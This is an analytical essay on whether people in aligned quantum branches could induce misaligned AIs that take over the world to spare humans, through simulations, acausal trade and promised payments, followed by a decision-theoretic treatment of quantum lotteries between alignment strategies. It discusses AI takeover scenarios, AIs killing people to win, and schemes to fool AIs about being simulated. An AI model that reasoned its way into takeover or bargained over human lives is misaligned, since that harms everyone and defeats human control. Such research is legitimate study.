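Even if a quantum lottery produces aligned branches, people in other branches benefit only if the AIs ruling those branches expect a payment for sparing humans. David Matolcsi described such a payment in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and Nate Soares and others criticized the plan in the comments. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson.

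### Matolcsi's offer

If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, the plan is for people to then simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that can take over a world but has not yet built anything much smarter than itself.

To earn its reward, an AI that takes over must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation, and it gets no planets if it tries to find out first.

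Matolcsi would give an AI ten real planets for full compliance, and fewer if it killed people while taking over. An AI that permanently left some free human population alive would still get two planets. An AI that refused would get a computer to run on, at best. Matolcsi rules out punishment because it is wrong and because a smart AI might ignore threats.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and gives a probability σ to being in one of these simulations. By complying, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one planet, Earth, if it is not. Complying is better on average if

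10σ > 1 − σ

which means that σ must be above 1/11, or about 9%. People in the aligned branches can raise σ by running more simulations. If they run n in each aligned branch, and the AI weighs real and simulated worlds alike, then

σ = nW / (nW + 1 − W)

where W is the success weight. When W is 0.001, 100 simulations per aligned branch are just enough to bring σ above 1/11, and 999 bring it to one half.

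The same deal can work as acausal trade, even if the AI is sure that its world is real. The AI may reason that people in aligned branches will make paperclips for it if they predict that it spares humans. Soares argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter to such an AI, because it cares how many paperclips its decision produces, not how many copies of it are deciding. Matolcsi largely agreed. To a paperclip maximizer, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi would still run the million simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less cleverly about other branches.

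An AI that mainly wants to survive, or to finish a limited task, gains little from owning a universe and might settle for less. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

### The price of sparing humans

Let c be the fraction of its resources that a misaligned AI loses by sparing humans, and let f be the fraction that people in aligned branches spend on payments. Assume that the AIs value resources in proportion to their amount and to the weight of the branch they are in. If every misaligned AI accepts, the AIs lose c(1 − W) in total and gain fW. They come out ahead only if fW is larger, so the payers must offer at least

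f = c(1 − W)/W

Earth is a tiny part of c. An AI that took the planet apart immediately could launch its spacecraft sooner and reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. Aliens expanding toward Earth would take more than that in a year. Matolcsi argues that they are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have arrived already, and concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million. A simple model in which both sides expand at the same speed and meet halfway gives a loss about three times as large.

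If c is 10⁻⁸ and W is 0.001, then f is about 10⁻⁵, so people in the aligned branches would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of their resources. By Ord's figures, about 15 billion galaxies are within reach, so they would give up about 150,000 galaxies.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives a lower estimate of what an AI would give up to keep people alive. Greenblatt expects that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of its resources. The AI might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Keeping them only as uploads, computer simulations of scanned brains, might use about a trillionth.

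| Weight of aligned branches (W) | Share to pay if c = 10⁻⁸ (a year's delay) | Share to pay if c = 10⁻⁹ (Greenblatt's ceiling) | Share to pay if c = 10⁻¹² (uploads only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | more than everything | everything | 0.1% |

Matolcsi thought that enough people care about their families and friends to raise one part in ten million quite easily. At a cost of 10⁻⁸, that budget is enough only if W is at least 9%.

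The formula also explains Soares's figure of 2⁻⁷⁵. Nobody can pay more than everything they have, so f cannot exceed 1, and W must be at least about as large as c. In a universe with 2⁷⁵ stars (about 4 × 10²²), one star is 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total. If W is also 2⁻⁷⁵, people in the aligned branches could buy one star for each misaligned branch by giving up their whole universe. Soares meant the figure as this limit, not as an estimate of W.

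But if the AI loses a year and not just a star, the aligned branches reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. If a year's delay loses the AI 10⁻⁸ of the universe, they can't cover that loss once W falls below 10⁻⁸, which takes about 27 fair coin tosses, compared with 75 for a star. If W is one in 10 billion, they would need two universes to pay for a year's delay even at Ord's lower figure.

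### Costs that no payment could cover

Greenblatt lists several cases in which a small incentive would fail. An AI might be so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of what it wants by waiting a month. If W is 0.001, the aligned branches would then have to give up more than 0.1% of their resources. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that slowed down for the sake of humans would lose much of its share. Or an AI might never get around to something so minor, much as large organizations neglect cheap good deeds unrelated to their main business.

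Payment has the least influence on what an AI does during the takeover itself. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of taking over from 98% to 99%. Sparing them would then reduce its expected gain by about 1%, and with W at 0.001, aligned branches would need ten universes to compensate it. Payment can therefore persuade mainly an AI that has already won to spare people. Matolcsi accepts this, and thinks an AI might attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that helped it win, though it would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea.

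Greenblatt guessed that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25% chance of extinction. These figures already include some chance of payment. Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of the chance that an AI would care slightly about keeping humans alive to trade of all kinds, and 40% to the AI's own preferences. One reader of the notes saw only a 1% chance that trade with other human branches would motivate an AI to keep people alive because, as Soares also argued, if people lose, they probably lose in nearly every branch, and the survivors have very little to bargain with.

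### Finding the right AI to pay

Misaligned AIs in different branches may want different things. Soares imagined that humans survive in 1% of branches, while one AI makes paperclips in another 1%, a different AI makes giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. The survivors would have trouble working out which AIs killed the humans in other branches, and would have many kinds of AI to pay.

Matolcsi answered that variety alone doesn't raise the price. Let rᵢ be the share of the misaligned weight in which the AI has goal i, and bᵢ the share of the payment that goes to that goal. AIs with goal i should accept if

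fWbᵢ > c(1 − W)rᵢ

If the payers divide their money in the same proportions as the goals occur, bᵢ equals rᵢ and the two cancel in the formula, so a million goals cost no more than one. Misjudging these proportions raises the price. For example, if paperclip makers are ten times as common as the payers believe, the payers must spend ten times as much to win them over.

Soares thinks the mistakes would be astronomically large. He compares the problem to a gas that someone squeezed into the corner of a box long ago and then released. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules today, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backward. Survivors could likewise invent any number of plausible lost civilizations, but nearly all would have next to no weight in reality. Each extra bit of uncertainty halves the payment that reaches AIs that exist.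 Soares guessed that distant payers would have more than 50 such bits left, and thought 1,000 quite possible. At 50 bits, the price in the example rises from one part in 100,000 of a universe to about 10 billion universes.

Another commenter suggested that payers' errors would cancel out. A payer who misjudges one AI's goals may be describing an AI in another branch, and payers elsewhere will make the opposite mistake. The errors would cancel if the wrongly imagined AIs exist somewhere with similar weight, but Soares argues that most of them do not.

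Matolcsi's own reply was that the AI is just as ignorant. A young AI does not know which civilizations really occur, so it cannot tell a real one from a plausible invention. If civilizations solve alignment in half of all branches and run two simulations in each of those, an AI that knows only this should give a 2/3 chance to being in a simulation. Matolcsi argued that the many odd details it then learns about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the name of its creator, are equally surprising in a real world and a simulated one, so they should not change the odds. Soares replied that the AI should favor the simpler explanation. It can describe a real world by specifying a branch, but to describe a simulated one it must also specify which of an enormous number of possible simulations the people in that branch chose to run. Neither convinced the other, and Matolcsi proposed that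 outside judges settle the question for $100.

A plain trade may need much less information than either of them assumed. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether the payers know who created it, as long as they make paperclips. Payers therefore need to know how often each goal occurs, and can ignore the different histories that lead to the same goal. Estimating those frequencies could still be difficult if training on human text gives AIs peculiar goals, and nobody has estimated how many bits of uncertainty would remain.

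Those in aligned branches may also find some AIs' goals repulsive. Matolcsi considers an AI that wants to do something terrible to conscious beings, and suggests offering it a substitute. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones. If no substitute were acceptable to both sides, the AI would have no reason to spare anyone.

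### What a deliberate draw changes

The 2024 debate was about branches that differ by natural luck. Nobody in it asked how a deliberate quantum lottery would affect the payment, so the conclusions here are inferences from the arguments on both sides.

A lottery removes a conflict that Soares saw between closeness and weight. People whose branch split off a few weeks ago would care most about the victims, who are nearly the same people, but these branches have hardly any weight if luck has to save them in those few weeks. Branches that split off generations ago may contain far more survivors, but those survivors would be strangers to the victims and would have many other lost populations to help. With a lottery, developers can choose the weight of a recent split. If they hold the draw, with a reserve probability, q, of 0.001, just before a decisive training run, and only the alternative strategy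 works, aligned branches will have 0.1% of the weight. Everyone in them will share the victims' memories up to that week, and the victims they could help save will include other versions of their own children.

People may feel less attached to their counterparts than this suggests. Soares described a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and was sad that somebody else would get to eat it, even though that person was another version of the friend.

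A public lottery would also leave survivors a record of the strategies and the odds of each. Soares doubted that survivors could distinguish populations that really died from ones that never existed. But if many-worlds is true, they would know from this record that people much like themselves had followed the preferred strategy in branches with a weight of 1 − q.

Survivors might even be able to recreate the AI that won in the other branches. Soares argued that branches where survivors have the misaligned AI's exact code are very poor, because they must have split off when it was almost too late. But a lottery can give such branches as much weight as the developers want. If the developers prepare the code, data and seed for every strategy before the draw, survivors could later repeat the fatal training run under the supervision of their own aligned AI and learn the resulting AI's goals. The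 copy would be imperfect, because hardware noise and human decisions after the draw would make the real AIs vary. Survivors would therefore probably learn a range of likely goals and how common each one is.

Quantum training seeds make this harder. A fixed seed leaves one training run to repeat, apart from the noise, while a 32-bit quantum seed creates about 4.3 billion. If the goals fall into a few large groups, the survivors need only a sample, since 1,000 runs would almost certainly reveal any goal that arises from at least 1% of seeds. If every seed led to a different goal, they would have to repeat all the runs, which a civilization with billions of galaxies could probably do. But they could not repeat every possible run if developers had added fresh quantum numbers throughout training, as some versions of goedelpilled's proposal would. Developers who hope for a payment should therefore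 prefer to choose between strategies with a single recorded quantum draw and use ordinary fixed seeds within each strategy. They would give up whatever chance a quantum seed had of producing an aligned AI by itself.

The price formula also limits how small q can be. Assuming the only aligned branches are those that drew the alternative, people in them would need ten universes to pay for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper figure if q is one in a billion. If they are willing to spend one part in a million of their universe, q has to be at least about 1%, and if they are willing to spend one part in a thousand, q can be as low as 1 in 100,000.

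### Rival offers

Soares pointed out that misaligned AIs in other branches, as well as human survivors, might make offers to the paperclip maker. One might promise to turn two of its own planets into paperclips if the paperclip maker turned one planet into staples. If that AI's branch had more weight than the human one, its offer would be worth more. Soares also thought that if anyone did trade to save humanity, it would more likely be a group of distant alien civilizations than humans in other branches.

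Matolcsi expected humans to outbid a rival AI that values every planet equally, because many people would give up several planets to save Earth. Such an AI would never give up more than one planet's worth of its own resources to gain one elsewhere, adjusted for branch weight. The AI receiving the offers may also be able to accept both, since sparing humans uses only the fraction c of its universe and it can still trade the rest to the staple maker.

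Rival simulations are another threat. One commenter noted that an AI that had conquered the universe could also simulate young AIs, and could run far more simulations than the human survivors could. A young AI would then probably be in a simulation that doesn't reward it for sparing humans. This doesn't change the decision for an AI that counts real paperclips, because in such a simulation it gets nothing whether or not it spares the humans. It can therefore consider only the cases where its choice matters. To change the decision, the rival would have to reward young AIs for refusing the human offer, and commit more resources to this than the humans commit to their offer.

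The same commenter doubted that either side needed simulations. They argued that if humans have a small chance p of winning, ordinary bargaining should give them a share roughly proportional to p when they lose. That share might keep humanity alive for a billion years or for one year, and the commenter saw no particular reason to expect either.

### Whether survivors would keep the promise

Several readers told Matolcsi that nobody can make this promise today, because nothing a person does now can bind whoever controls the far future. One reader compared it to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures when they grow up, which the adult ignores. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. The reader disagreed, arguing that people today care little about small fractions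 of their wealth because they soon run out of good ways to spend more, while future people who want to create as much happiness as possible could use every galaxy.

Matolcsi wanted to make the promise because of this danger. Someone who is afraid that an AI will kill their family gladly offers ten planets. A million years later, with the family safe, the same person may think ten planets an absurd amount to give. By Ord's figures, a year's delay loses three galaxies for each Earth saved, or 150 by Matolcsi's upper figure. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would fill those galaxies with happy people rather than save the other Earths. Soares added that one big universe may be worth more than two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more together than apart.

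But the deal does not need everyone's support. People who own 0.1% of all resources could raise one part in 100,000 by giving 1% of what they have. Matolcsi expects a good future to include at least a few people willing to do that, if they can spend their property as they like. They might still hesitate over the simulations, which would put conscious people through an AI takeover. Matolcsi suggests using actors or beings without feelings for the human roles, or giving the simulated people an afterlife good enough that they are glad to have existed.

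A misaligned AI cannot be certain about any of this, but it doesn't have to be. If it gives a probability h that the survivors will pay, the minimum offer becomes

c(1 − W)/(hW)

One commenter on Matolcsi's post supposed that a young AI would put h at about 0.5, which would only double the price. If the AI put the chance of payment at 1%, the price in the example would rise to one part in a thousand.

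Promising too firmly is also risky, because an AI that knows people will pay for their counterparts' lives might threaten those lives to get paid. One reader called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the plan after AI has transformed the world. Matolcsi agreed not to make a blanket promise, and proposed to go ahead only if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the trade-off still looked roughly as it had in 2024.

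In a quantum lottery, everyone involved could sign the promise before the draw, when nobody knows which strategy will come up or which one works. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumor, whom no one would admit to a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt answered that a person could join the pool at age ten, before starting to smoke. Signing before the draw is like joining early, but it doesn't stop the winners from breaking their word.

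### An AI that knows it has won

By the time a misaligned AI decides what to do with humans, it knows that it has won. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory, shows why this knowledge might make the offer worthless. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay gains you $4,950 on average. After the coin has landed tails, paying seems only to lose you $100.

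The kind of coin the predictor uses matters. If it is a quantum coin and many-worlds is true, the coin landed heads in a real branch, and somebody there has $10,000 because the predictor expected the person to pay. But if the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead, and the digit is unfavorable, nobody in any branch receives the money. Paying then makes sense only to someone who sticks to the plan that looked best before they knew the digit. Updateless decision theory recommends this, but even its supporters say it has many open problems, and Soares admits that nobody has a good account of how it should treat logical facts.

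If humans lost because no available alignment method could have worked, an AI that has taken over can conclude, once it understands this, that there are no aligned branches of this kind and so nobody in them to pay it. If humans lost because a quantum lottery selected a method that fails instead of one that works, the AI will still conclude that aligned branches with a weight of q exist, even after it learns everything about alignment and looks up the result of the draw. In this second case, a better understanding makes the offer more credible, so the AI would not need to decide early, while it still knows little, as it must in Matolcsi's simulations.

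This difference can also give the payers a reason to pay. One commenter on Matolcsi's post cares only about what is real and sees no reason to make sacrifices for worlds that turned out not to exist. A payment would rescue nobody if a logical fact had settled the matter in humanity's favor. But if a quantum draw settled it and many-worlds is true, the people in the losing branches are as real as the payers, so someone who cares only about what is real has a reason to help them.

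Even then, the AI must care about what happens in other branches. A paperclip maximizer might, but an AI that wants a high reward on its own computer gains nothing from a reward elsewhere. The AI must also see its decision as connected to the payers' prediction. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of its action count, and since nothing it does can affect another branch, it should take the planet. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the action that would be the best news, and sparing humans is good news because it suggests that the payers predicted it and are making paperclips. Only the simulation version can give an AI that reasons causally a reason to spare humans, because if it is in a simulation, its behavior causes the reward.

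Nobody knows whether a powerful AI would reason causally or acausally. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the first AI to take over would reason causally, as many humans seem to, though a commenter disagreed that humans do, citing how they respond to threats. Some people expect capable AIs to adopt whichever decision theory gains them the most, but according to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an acausal theory can be best by its own standard without helping the agents that follow it to acquire resources or spread. Developers also have no obvious way to train an AI to reason acausally, because they can reward it only for what it does in their own branch. Acausal reasoning would not in itself make an AI kind, and Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* partly to correct the belief that agents that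 reason this way are friendly to one another.

Some AIs might respond to distant offers for simpler reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes AIs that want to gain influence by being deployed, or want something that leads almost directly to such influence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) raises the possibility that remote incentives could sway them, since satisfying many of them would take few resources. That would help people making such offers only if they could deliver what the AI wants. People in another branch cannot deploy an AI in this one or raise its reward, so they would have to make it believe that it might be in one of their simulations. Other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could bribe the same AI directly.

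## Whether randomizing is wise if all branches are real

A quantum lottery makes some branches better and others worse, so people need a way to compare a gain in one branch with a loss in another. The usual method is to multiply the value of each branch by its weight and add the results. Some philosophers argue that this is the only rational method, while others think people may also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the branches. None of them discusses lotteries between alignment strategies, so the conclusions here about such lotteries are inferences from their arguments.

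### Value in proportion to weight

Suppose that outcome i has a value of vᵢ and occurs in branches with a total weight of wᵢ. The usual method gives the whole future a value of

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Someone who thinks each quantum measurement has only one result uses the same formula, with probabilities instead of branch weights. This person and someone who thinks all branches are real make the same choices if they value the outcomes in the same way.

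If an aligned future is worth 1 and a future lost to misaligned AI is worth 0, V equals the success weight, W. A lottery cannot raise the average of W above what the most promising strategy offers, so on this view randomizing has no value in itself, and giving any weight to a worse option lowers that average.

In 1999 David Deutsch argued that anyone who believes in many-worlds and accepts some basic principles of rational choice must use branch weights in this way. The philosopher David Wallace made the argument rigorous in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). If the proof works, many-worlds does better here than ordinary decision theory, which simply assumes that people should match their bets to known chances.

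The proof starts with a fair quantum coin. One bet pays a prize on heads, and another pays the same prize on tails. Suppose that after the payment people destroy every record of how the coin landed. This may split the world further, but it changes nobody's prize, and one of Wallace's axioms is that rational people don't care about splitting itself. With the records gone, both bets lead to the same physical state, in which branches with half the total weight contain a prize. Another axiom is that rational people value a physical state the same however it came about, so they must value the two bets equally.

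Now suppose the prize goes to branches with 2/3 of the weight. As in the earlier example of the unequal coin, the winners can toss a second coin that affects nothing, which leaves three groups of equal weight, two of them with a prize. So the bet must be worth as much as one that pays on two of three equally weighted results. This step needs another axiom, diachronic consistency, which requires people's preferences to agree with those of their future selves. If the winners don't mind tossing the extra coin, the person who placed the bet shouldn't either.

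To compare prizes, Wallace gives the best a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. A vacation scores 0.6 if someone is indifferent between getting it in every branch and getting the best prize in 60% of branches by weight and the worst prize in the rest. A rational person then ranks all bets by the sum of these scores, weighted by branch weight.

The scores need not be proportional to money. As Sean Carroll explains in *Quantum Mechanics and Decision Theory* (2012), a second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first, and the "value points" in Deutsch's argument allow for this. People can be as cautious about money as they like, but once they have scored an outcome, they must count it twice as much when it has twice the weight.

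### Weight as a measure of care

The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts the weighting but not the usual explanation for it. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), she argues that people who know they will split have nothing to be uncertain about, since they know they will see each result. A branch's weight measures how much they should care about what happens there. In her example, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a quantum measurement. If they sign, one future self gets chocolate and the other has to eat olives. If they don't, neither gets any food. If the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, the person should sign when the chocolate branch has more than half the weight.

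Greaves doubts that Deutsch and Wallace's earlier proofs could persuade someone who disagreed. Those proofs assume that how people carry out a measurement makes no difference. But one device might produce two branches and another a hundred, which would matter to someone who cares equally about every branch. She answers that nobody can follow such a rule, because there is no definite number of branches. She concludes that people should accept weighting branches as more or less a basic principle, since there is no sensible alternative.

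Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, still defends branch counting, with a rule that counts branches at the moment when a person looks at a result. This avoids one of Wallace's objections, that the odds from counting change whenever a branch splits again. In a lottery run on ten fair quantum bits, where one of the 1,024 equally weighted results selects the alternative, counting and weighting at first both give odds of 1 in 1,024. But on Khawaja's rule, the organizers could change the odds by making extra quantum measurements in some of the branches before anyone looked, which makes the rule hard to accept as advice for a decision about AI.

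Counting every new branch in full also has strange moral consequences. In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This*, Carroll imagines a machine that only measures electrons. Each measurement splits the world in two, so if the world is good on the whole and every copy counts in full, each measurement doubles the total good. The machine's owner would be the most moral person who ever lived, although nobody else would notice any difference. *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes someone choosing when to have an unpleasant procedure. If all their later copies counted in full, they should have it today, before there are more copies to suffer it, even if that made it last all day.

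Carroll avoids these results by multiplying the value of each branch by its weight. Splitting a branch then divides its existing value among lower-weight branches and adds no value. A QRNG that only creates more branches is therefore worthless, and the value of a quantum lottery depends on the outcomes it changes.

### If the first good branches matter most

A person might think that having some aligned branches matters more than adding a few when there are already many. The value of W is then concave, meaning each addition to W is worth less than the one before. The LessWrong post's case for choosing a plan that relies on someone's clever idea over one that relies on a theorem rests on this view. A commenter made the more general point that anyone whose moral theory is concave in the number of existing worlds should prefer risks that are decorrelated across them, and added that many moral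 theories have this property.

The square root of W is a simple concave function under which success in a quarter of the branches is worth half as much as success in all of them. The table compares it with the usual linear method for strategies that succeed or fail independently. The preferred strategy has a 50% chance of working.

| Policy | Average of W | Average of √W |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred strategy in every branch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
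| A fair quantum coin between two strategies with a 50% chance each | 0.5 | 0.604 |
| An alternative with a 10% chance, at q = 0.001 | 0.4996 | 0.5014 |
| The same alternative at q = 0.012 | 0.495 | 0.503 |
| The same alternative at q = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.493 |

With the square root, the lottery is slightly better than no lottery at q = 0.1%, best at about 1.2%, and worse than no lottery at 10%. Even people who care a lot about having some success should therefore give a much worse strategy only a small share of the weight.

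Other concave functions can give a different answer. In 5% of cases only the alternative strategy works, and in 45% only the preferred one does. A very small lottery is worthwhile only if the first bit of successful weight is worth more than nine times as much as the last (45/5). Someone who counts the first half of the weight three times as much as the second half has a concave value function but should still reject this lottery.

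The case for randomizing also depends on how many good futures exist in branches that don't descend from today. A LessWrong commenter discussed an AI that values paperclips less the more of them there are across all branches, and pointed out that other branches probably already contain some. Other branches probably contain aligned futures too. Let B be the total weight of good futures in those other branches, on a scale where all the branches descending from today have a weight of 1. If a person values the total at √(B + W), even a tiny lottery helps only if B is less than 1/80. Good futures in branches that split off 200 years ago could easily exceed this weight, because the branches descending from today are a tiny part of everything that has descended from that time. The concave argument is strongest for people who care about the near future of the people alive now, and much weaker for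 those who want good civilizations to exist somewhere.

### Caring about how outcomes are spread

The philosopher Huw Price denies that rationality requires people to add up value across branches. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argues that people can care about anything real, and that many-worlds makes the whole collection of branches real. Someone might prefer one distribution of outcomes across that collection to another. In his view, Deutsch and Wallace rule out such preferences by assuming that value lies within individual branches.

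Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his other leg, and he accepts a small risk of losing both. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the copy's remaining leg, leaving the copy with none. This makes the operation seem much worse to him, and learning that the copy is in a very low-weight branch doesn't help. People can ignore an unlikely victim in a single world because that victim probably doesn't exist, but if many-worlds is true, the victim certainly exists. Greaves had suggested saying that there is less of a person in a low-weight branch, but Price does not see why that should reduce anyone's concern for them.

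Price also compares the problem to leaving money to seven children. A parent can leave each child $1,000, or leave six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. The unequal choice makes nobody worse off, yet many people would consider it unjust. He concludes that concern for fairness can conflict with principles of rational choice that otherwise seem obvious.

His suggestions for judging branches conflict when applied to a quantum lottery. He thinks unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck, and that people might accept small sacrifices in most branches to ensure that one does extremely well. This favors creating a few successful branches. But he also suggests a rule against knowingly letting anyone fall below a certain level to give others modest benefits. In the 45% of cases where only the preferred strategy works, the lottery dooms people in 0.1% of branches who would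 otherwise have been safe.

Valuing equality is an even clearer reason to oppose the lottery. Carroll describes an experiment that produces either a very good result for everyone or a slightly good one. Someone who cares only about equality would allow it in a single world, where everyone gets the same result. If many-worlds is true, people in different branches get different results, so this person might object. Carroll thinks inequality between people in different branches should not matter much.

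*Inequality Penalty* quotes a podcast conversation in which the philosopher Lara Buchak asks Carroll to consider a hundred possible future selves. All of them could receive $1 million, or 98 could receive $1 million, one nothing and one $20 million. The unequal arrangement averages $1.18 million per self, but Buchak thinks it is up to Carroll how much weight to give each self. People who give extra weight to the worst-off selves may reject the unequal arrangement.

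Wallace answers that people can express much of Price's concern through the values they assign to outcomes. Someone who thinks suffering in any branch matters a great deal can give it a much worse score and still add up the scores across branches by weight. In the 2021 interview *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, by Wiblin and Harris, he accepts that learning many-worlds is true could make a person much more averse to risk. For example, someone who once drove home drunk without an accident might realize that they killed a person in another branch. Believing in many-worlds has not had this effect on him, and he thinks people should have taken such risks seriously anyway.

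A person who rejects a bad outcome however little weight it has is harder to accommodate. They might prefer a large reward to a small one, but take the small one to avoid any weight of a terrible punishment. This violates Wallace's axiom of continuity, which requires that a small enough change to an option should not reverse a clear preference. Wallace defends the axiom on the grounds that nobody can control branch weights with perfect precision. A rule against giving disaster any weight would also be useless for choosing an AI strategy, because every strategy leads to disaster in some branches of very low weight.

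Concave value is less vulnerable to this reply. Anyone can give aligned branches a value of √W without counting branches or making infinitely fine distinctions. It also doesn't directly contradict Wallace's theorem, which is about people who know the quantum state and therefore the W of each option. Such people choose the option with the largest W, which also has the largest √W. The two methods disagree only when people are uncertain about logical facts, such as which alignment strategy works.

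Wallace discusses a proposed counterexample from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student slightly prefers physics to history but would most like to study each in half the branches. Wallace asks what would stop the student who drew history from switching to physics after the draw, since that would not hurt the student in the other branch. If the student would switch, their plans are inconsistent over time. If not, then studying history because of the draw is worth more to them than studying it otherwise, and the usual method can score it higher.

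Developers who draw the alternative face the same temptation, because the preferred strategy still has a 50% chance of working in their branch, compared with 10% for the alternative. If they care only about their own branch, they will switch back, and the lottery will accomplish nothing. They have a reason to stay with the alternative only if they still value variety across all the branches.

Carroll describes a philanthropist who offers someone a million dollars if an electron is measured as spin up, in return for one dollar if it is spin down. This is a good deal before the measurement. But if the philanthropist arrives after the person has seen the result is spin down, the person has no reason to hand over a dollar. Another version of them is getting a million, but Carroll considers the two versions different people after the measurement.

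### Making catastrophe certain somewhere

A commenter on Sempere's post objected that if it is good in itself that a good future exists somewhere, it is presumably also bad in itself that a catastrophe exists somewhere, and randomizing makes both more likely. The commenter compared the first idea to valuing the original *Mona Lisa* more than a perfect duplicate. Sempere preferred the analogy of a trolley problem with one's family on the tracks, where someone might care a little about at least one of them surviving, in addition to how many survive.

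The objection is stronger for a lottery with unequal strategies than for a fair coin. At q = 0.001, the lottery raises the chance that some branches succeed from 50% to 55%, but it also raises the chance that some branches fail from 50% to 95%, because all branches now succeed only if both strategies work. Someone who gives equal weight to these two chances should reject the lottery.

Taking weight into account weakens this result but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a person values success at √W and counts failure as equally bad, at −√(1 − W). The preferred strategy alone gives an average of zero, and the lottery lowers this by about 0.013. With a fair coin between two equally promising strategies, the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

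The square-root argument for a lottery therefore needs a reason to treat success and failure differently. One possible reason is that an empty world lacks good things but contains nothing bad. But a misaligned AI might have to kill billions of people to leave a world empty, so this reason applies better to a painless extinction than to a violent takeover.

Some futures could also be worse than extinction, for example if an AI created enormous numbers of suffering beings. Suppose that the alternative has a 1% chance of leading to such a future and the preferred strategy has none. Let the suffering be D times as bad as an aligned future is good. By the usual method, the lottery's extra cost is

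0.001 × 0.01 × D

If D is 10, this is 0.0001, a quarter of the 0.0004 that the lottery already loses. If D is 100, it is 0.001. A small q helps somewhat, but much less for someone who thinks the first branches with suffering matter most. If we use a square root for both suffering and success, the lottery's advantage disappears once D is a little over 4.

The post about theorems and clever ideas acknowledges this problem. People who want a utopia somewhere and a hell nowhere might put more effort into preventing the worst futures. The author still thought that people should probably add up value across branches in the normal way, and that only their feelings about the result should change.

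### Who should accept the lottery

A cross-branch payment gives people who use the usual method a reason to randomize. Suppose the payment always works, and that without the lottery no branch would be aligned if the preferred strategy fails. With the lottery, people survive in every branch if at least one of the two strategies works, because the payment from aligned branches protects people in the others. The lottery raises the chance of this from 50% to 55%. With 8 billion people on Earth, it saves 400 million more lives on average. Without the payment, the same lottery would lose about 3 million lives on average.

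This gain does not require a concave view of value, since adding up branches by weight is enough to count it as an improvement. Once W is large enough to fund the payment, people survive in all branches instead of almost none. Each person's own odds of surviving also improve, which a lottery without a payment cannot achieve.

The loss from the lottery is mostly in resources. A misaligned AI that spares humans leaves them Earth but keeps the rest of its universe. The lottery reduces the average weight of branches in which humans control their future by 0.0004. With about 15 billion galaxies within reach, this is an average loss of 6 million galaxies per branch.

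Let L be the value of sparing everyone now alive and leaving them Earth, and let R be the value of everything else in an aligned future. The payment itself is small enough to ignore. The lottery changes the total value by

0.05L − 0.0004R

It is therefore worthwhile if L is more than 0.8% of R. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and would be content for them to keep Earth, should accept it. So should someone who values a future in space but would give up 1% of it to save everyone they know.

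People who value resources linearly should refuse. For a total utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy beings, L is a tiny fraction of R, because Earth is one planet in a universe with about 10²² stars. Lowering q reduces the loss but increases what the survivors must give up. The table assumes that sparing humans takes one part in 100 million of a misaligned AI's resources, the upper figure for a year's delay.

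| Reserve probability (q) | Share of their universe that survivors must pay | Smallest L that justifies the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 8% of R |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% of R |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 0.008% of R |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0.00008% of R |

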